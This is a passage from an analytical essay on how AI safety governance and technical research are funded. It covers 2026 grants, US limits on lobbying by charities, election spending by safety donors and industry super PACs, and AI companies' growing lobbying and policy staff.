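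Staffing also affected how money was split between governance and technical safety. The governance team had nine people in early 2025 and aimed to give over $150 million a year, according to Open Philanthropy's *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor*. Late that year the technical team had only three grantmakers, according to Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*. Both teams were short of people to assess grants, so the split partly reflects whom the funder managed to hire, not just its judgement about which field deserves more.

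### Grants in 2026

Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI in 2026, and committed $352 million in August. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant is probably larger than everything the governance team gave in 2025, though it may cover several years. Redwood Research, another technical group, will receive more than $70 million over two years.

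The closest equivalent in governance to a grant of this size is $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, most of whose staff McAleese counts as non-technical. Policy institutes have received much less. IAPS, for example, received a two-year grant of $11.5 million in April 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*.

These examples suggest that funding for technical research is pulling ahead, but Coefficient Giving chose them to illustrate its ambitions, and they cover less than a third of the year's expected total. Coefficient Giving is also expanding its policy work. In 2026 it set up a US AI policy team under Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank IFP. Each new grantmaker on the team should allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*. The governance team has separately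 sought a grantmaker to fund polling, advertising and coalition-building (Coefficient Giving's *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications*), which is much closer to the advocacy that Green-Lowe wanted donors to support.

Other funders may also change the balance. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* does not divide their giving by field, but it expects Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, to increase its giving from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026. It also expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which made no such grants in 2025. The foundation's wealth comes largely from its stake in OpenAI. Its AI safety priorities are biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people, and do not include rules for AI developers.

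### The limit on lobbying by charities

The US tax code restricts lobbying by charities, so people who want to change American law cannot spend charitable grants as freely as technical researchers, who can use them for almost any research they like.

Most American think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. They may not support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of their work. Because "substantial" is vague, most charities can choose to follow a formula instead. They may then spend on lobbying up to 20 per cent of their first $500,000 of annual spending, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, with a maximum of $1 million.

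The grant to IAPS comes to about $5.75 million a year. A charity that spent that amount could use about $437,500 of it for lobbying:

$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + 5% × $4,250,000 = $437,500

That is 7.6 per cent of its spending. The limit reaches its $1 million maximum at $17 million of annual spending, so a charity that spends $50 million can use only 2 per cent of that for lobbying. Private foundations face stricter rules. They pay a heavy tax on any money they spend on lobbying and may not earmark grants for it, but they can give general support to a charity that lobbies.

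Lobbying here means only asking legislators to back or reject particular legislation, or asking the public to urge them to do so. A charity can brief a congressional office on how model testing works, publish a balanced analysis of a bill, or comment on an agency's draft rules without using any of its lobbying allowance. Most governance research and much private advice are therefore unaffected.

Anyone who wants to do more needs a different kind of organisation.

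| | Lobbying | Elections | Gifts tax-deductible | Donors public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Limited | May not back or oppose candidates | Yes | Usually not |
| 501(c)(4) social welfare group | Unlimited | Allowed if not its main activity | No | Usually not |
| Super PAC | Not its purpose | Unlimited spending, independent of candidates | No | Yes |

A large donor who saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar given to charity can give a think tank $1.54 million for the same net cost as giving $1 million to a 501(c)(4) group. Money already in a private foundation is even harder to spend on politics. These rules probably help explain why American AI governance has so many more researchers than advocates, since the largest pools of money are the hardest to spend on lobbying.

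### Money in the 2026 elections

Political donors have nevertheless appeared quickly. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported in mid-October that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 US elections, in both Democratic and Republican races. The total covers Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers that had raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its 501(c)(4) arm, as well as personal donations from researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research.

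The super PAC on the other side, Leading the Future, favours lighter regulation. By February, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other technology leaders had given it $50 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). Brockman later withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a staff revolt at OpenAI. The group still had more than $31 million at the end of June and had spent less than its opponents expected.

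These figures don't show which side spent more, because the $48 million is spending by many groups and people, while the $50 million is what one super PAC had received eight months earlier. All the figures also predate the 3 November vote, so they exclude the last weeks of the campaign, when spending is usually heaviest.

Several donors on the safety side gave because of Leading the Future. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he feared a repeat of 2024, when crypto money strongly influenced candidates' positions. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 to a super PAC linked to the advocacy group Public First Action, had a similar motive, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), so it does not have to name all its donors, and outsiders cannot tell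 how much of its money comes from people with a stake in an AI company.

By March 2026, employees of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving had personally donated $166,570 to the congressional campaigns of Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, according to Transformer's *Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving*. Both were state legislators who had sponsored AI safety bills. Several employees gave a candidate $7,000, the legal maximum for the primary and general elections combined.

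Political money is still small next to philanthropy. The $48 million for the whole election cycle is about a seventh of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI in August 2026. Political money is also less certain to do good. Some Democrats warn that Guardrails Alliance, by opposing certain Democratic candidates, could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI.

### The companies' lobbyists and policy staff

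OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That was 23 per cent more than in the second quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, the Washington watchdog POGO's analysis of official disclosures. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. That works out to an average of about $2.3 million a quarter in 2024 and 2025, and just over $6 million a quarter in 2026.

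Coefficient Giving's governance team gave about $35 million a quarter in 2025, nearly five times the companies' latest quarterly lobbying spending of $7.5 million. But most of the team's money cannot pay for lobbying. At that rate, the companies spend $30 million a year on lobbying, and thirty charities would each have to spend the legal maximum to match them.

POGO's figure is an incomplete measure of the industry's influence. It leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, and federal disclosures do not cover advertising, election spending or lobbying of state governments. But some of the $7.5 million has little to do with safety rules. Nvidia, for instance, has a strong interest in which chips it may export to China.

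The companies are also building up their own policy staff. In September 2026 OpenAI announced three hires for its work with state governments (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*). Jessica Schumer was chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and later ran Amazon's public policy work in New York. Caulder Harvill-Childs came from Meta and had worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House of Representatives. Thomas MacLellan has more than twenty years' experience in cyber security and public policy, some of it at the National Governors Association.

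OpenAI wants large states to adopt similar rules that then become a national standard in practice, since Congress has struggled to pass technology laws. The company has influenced AI transparency laws in California and New York. Each of the three people covers a region or subject in which an independent governance group might have nobody.

Anthropic is hiring someone to build a "presidential engagement" programme for the 2028 election, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election*. The team will offer to educate candidates in both parties about AI policy, prepare Anthropic's executives to meet them, and plan for the transition to a new administration. It will also manage the company's political funding.

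Several of these hires had worked in government, the experience governance employers find hardest to recruit. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors ties between officials and business, has publicly tracked former Biden officials' ties to the AI industry since August 2026 (Beaty 2026, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*). Philanthropies also recruit people with government experience. One Coefficient Giving policy adviser came from the office of a Democratic congressman in March 2026 and had earlier worked for TechNet, a technology industry association (Coefficient Giving, *Zachary Atran*).

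### Part of the field or its opposition

Company policy staff are employed to do AI governance work. They know what their companies' models can do and which safety measures are practical, and officials need that information to draft testing rules. Their employers also disagree about regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for regulation and slower AI development, while Leading the Future's backers want lighter rules. Counting company policy staff would make the governance field larger, and probably faster-growing, than it appears in McAleese's tables.

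The opposing view is that these people are mainly there to protect their employers. Bruce Freed, who heads the non-partisan Center for Political Accountability, saw Anthropic's programme as an effort "aimed at shaping or staving off government regulation or oversight". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That is an exaggeration, given the $48 million from safety donors, but his broader point holds because companies, unlike charities, can spend as much as they like on lobbying.

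If company lobbyists are the opposition, comparing governance only with technical research leaves out how much governance work depends on the size of that opposition. An interpretability researcher's result still holds if nobody else joins the field, but an advocate for mandatory audits may achieve nothing if the industry sends three people to argue against every one who argues for them. Governance could therefore grow faster than technical research and still lose influence. The companies' lobbying spending rose 61 per cent a year, well above the 34 per cent a year at which governance headcount grew from 2022 to 2025 on the middle estimate, although spending and headcount are not directly comparable.

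A donor deciding between a policy institute and an alignment laboratory still needs to compare governance with technical safety research. Comparing governance with the lobbying it faces answers a different question: whether governance is strong enough to get rules passed and enforced. That comparison doesn't require putting every company employee on one side. An employee may contribute useful expertise to a transparency law their employer supports, then work to defeat an audit requirement a month later. Counting the people and money for and against particular bills would be more informative.

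The size of the opposition also depends partly on what governance advocates do. Berger did not foresee how strongly opponents would organise against AI safety rules in 2024, and he wondered whether advocates had provoked some of this opposition by going too far. The first version of the California bill, for example, seems to have mobilised several influential critics. Eliosoff and Cohen then gave money to the other side in response to Leading the Future. Both sides can keep growing this way without either gaining much influence over the law.
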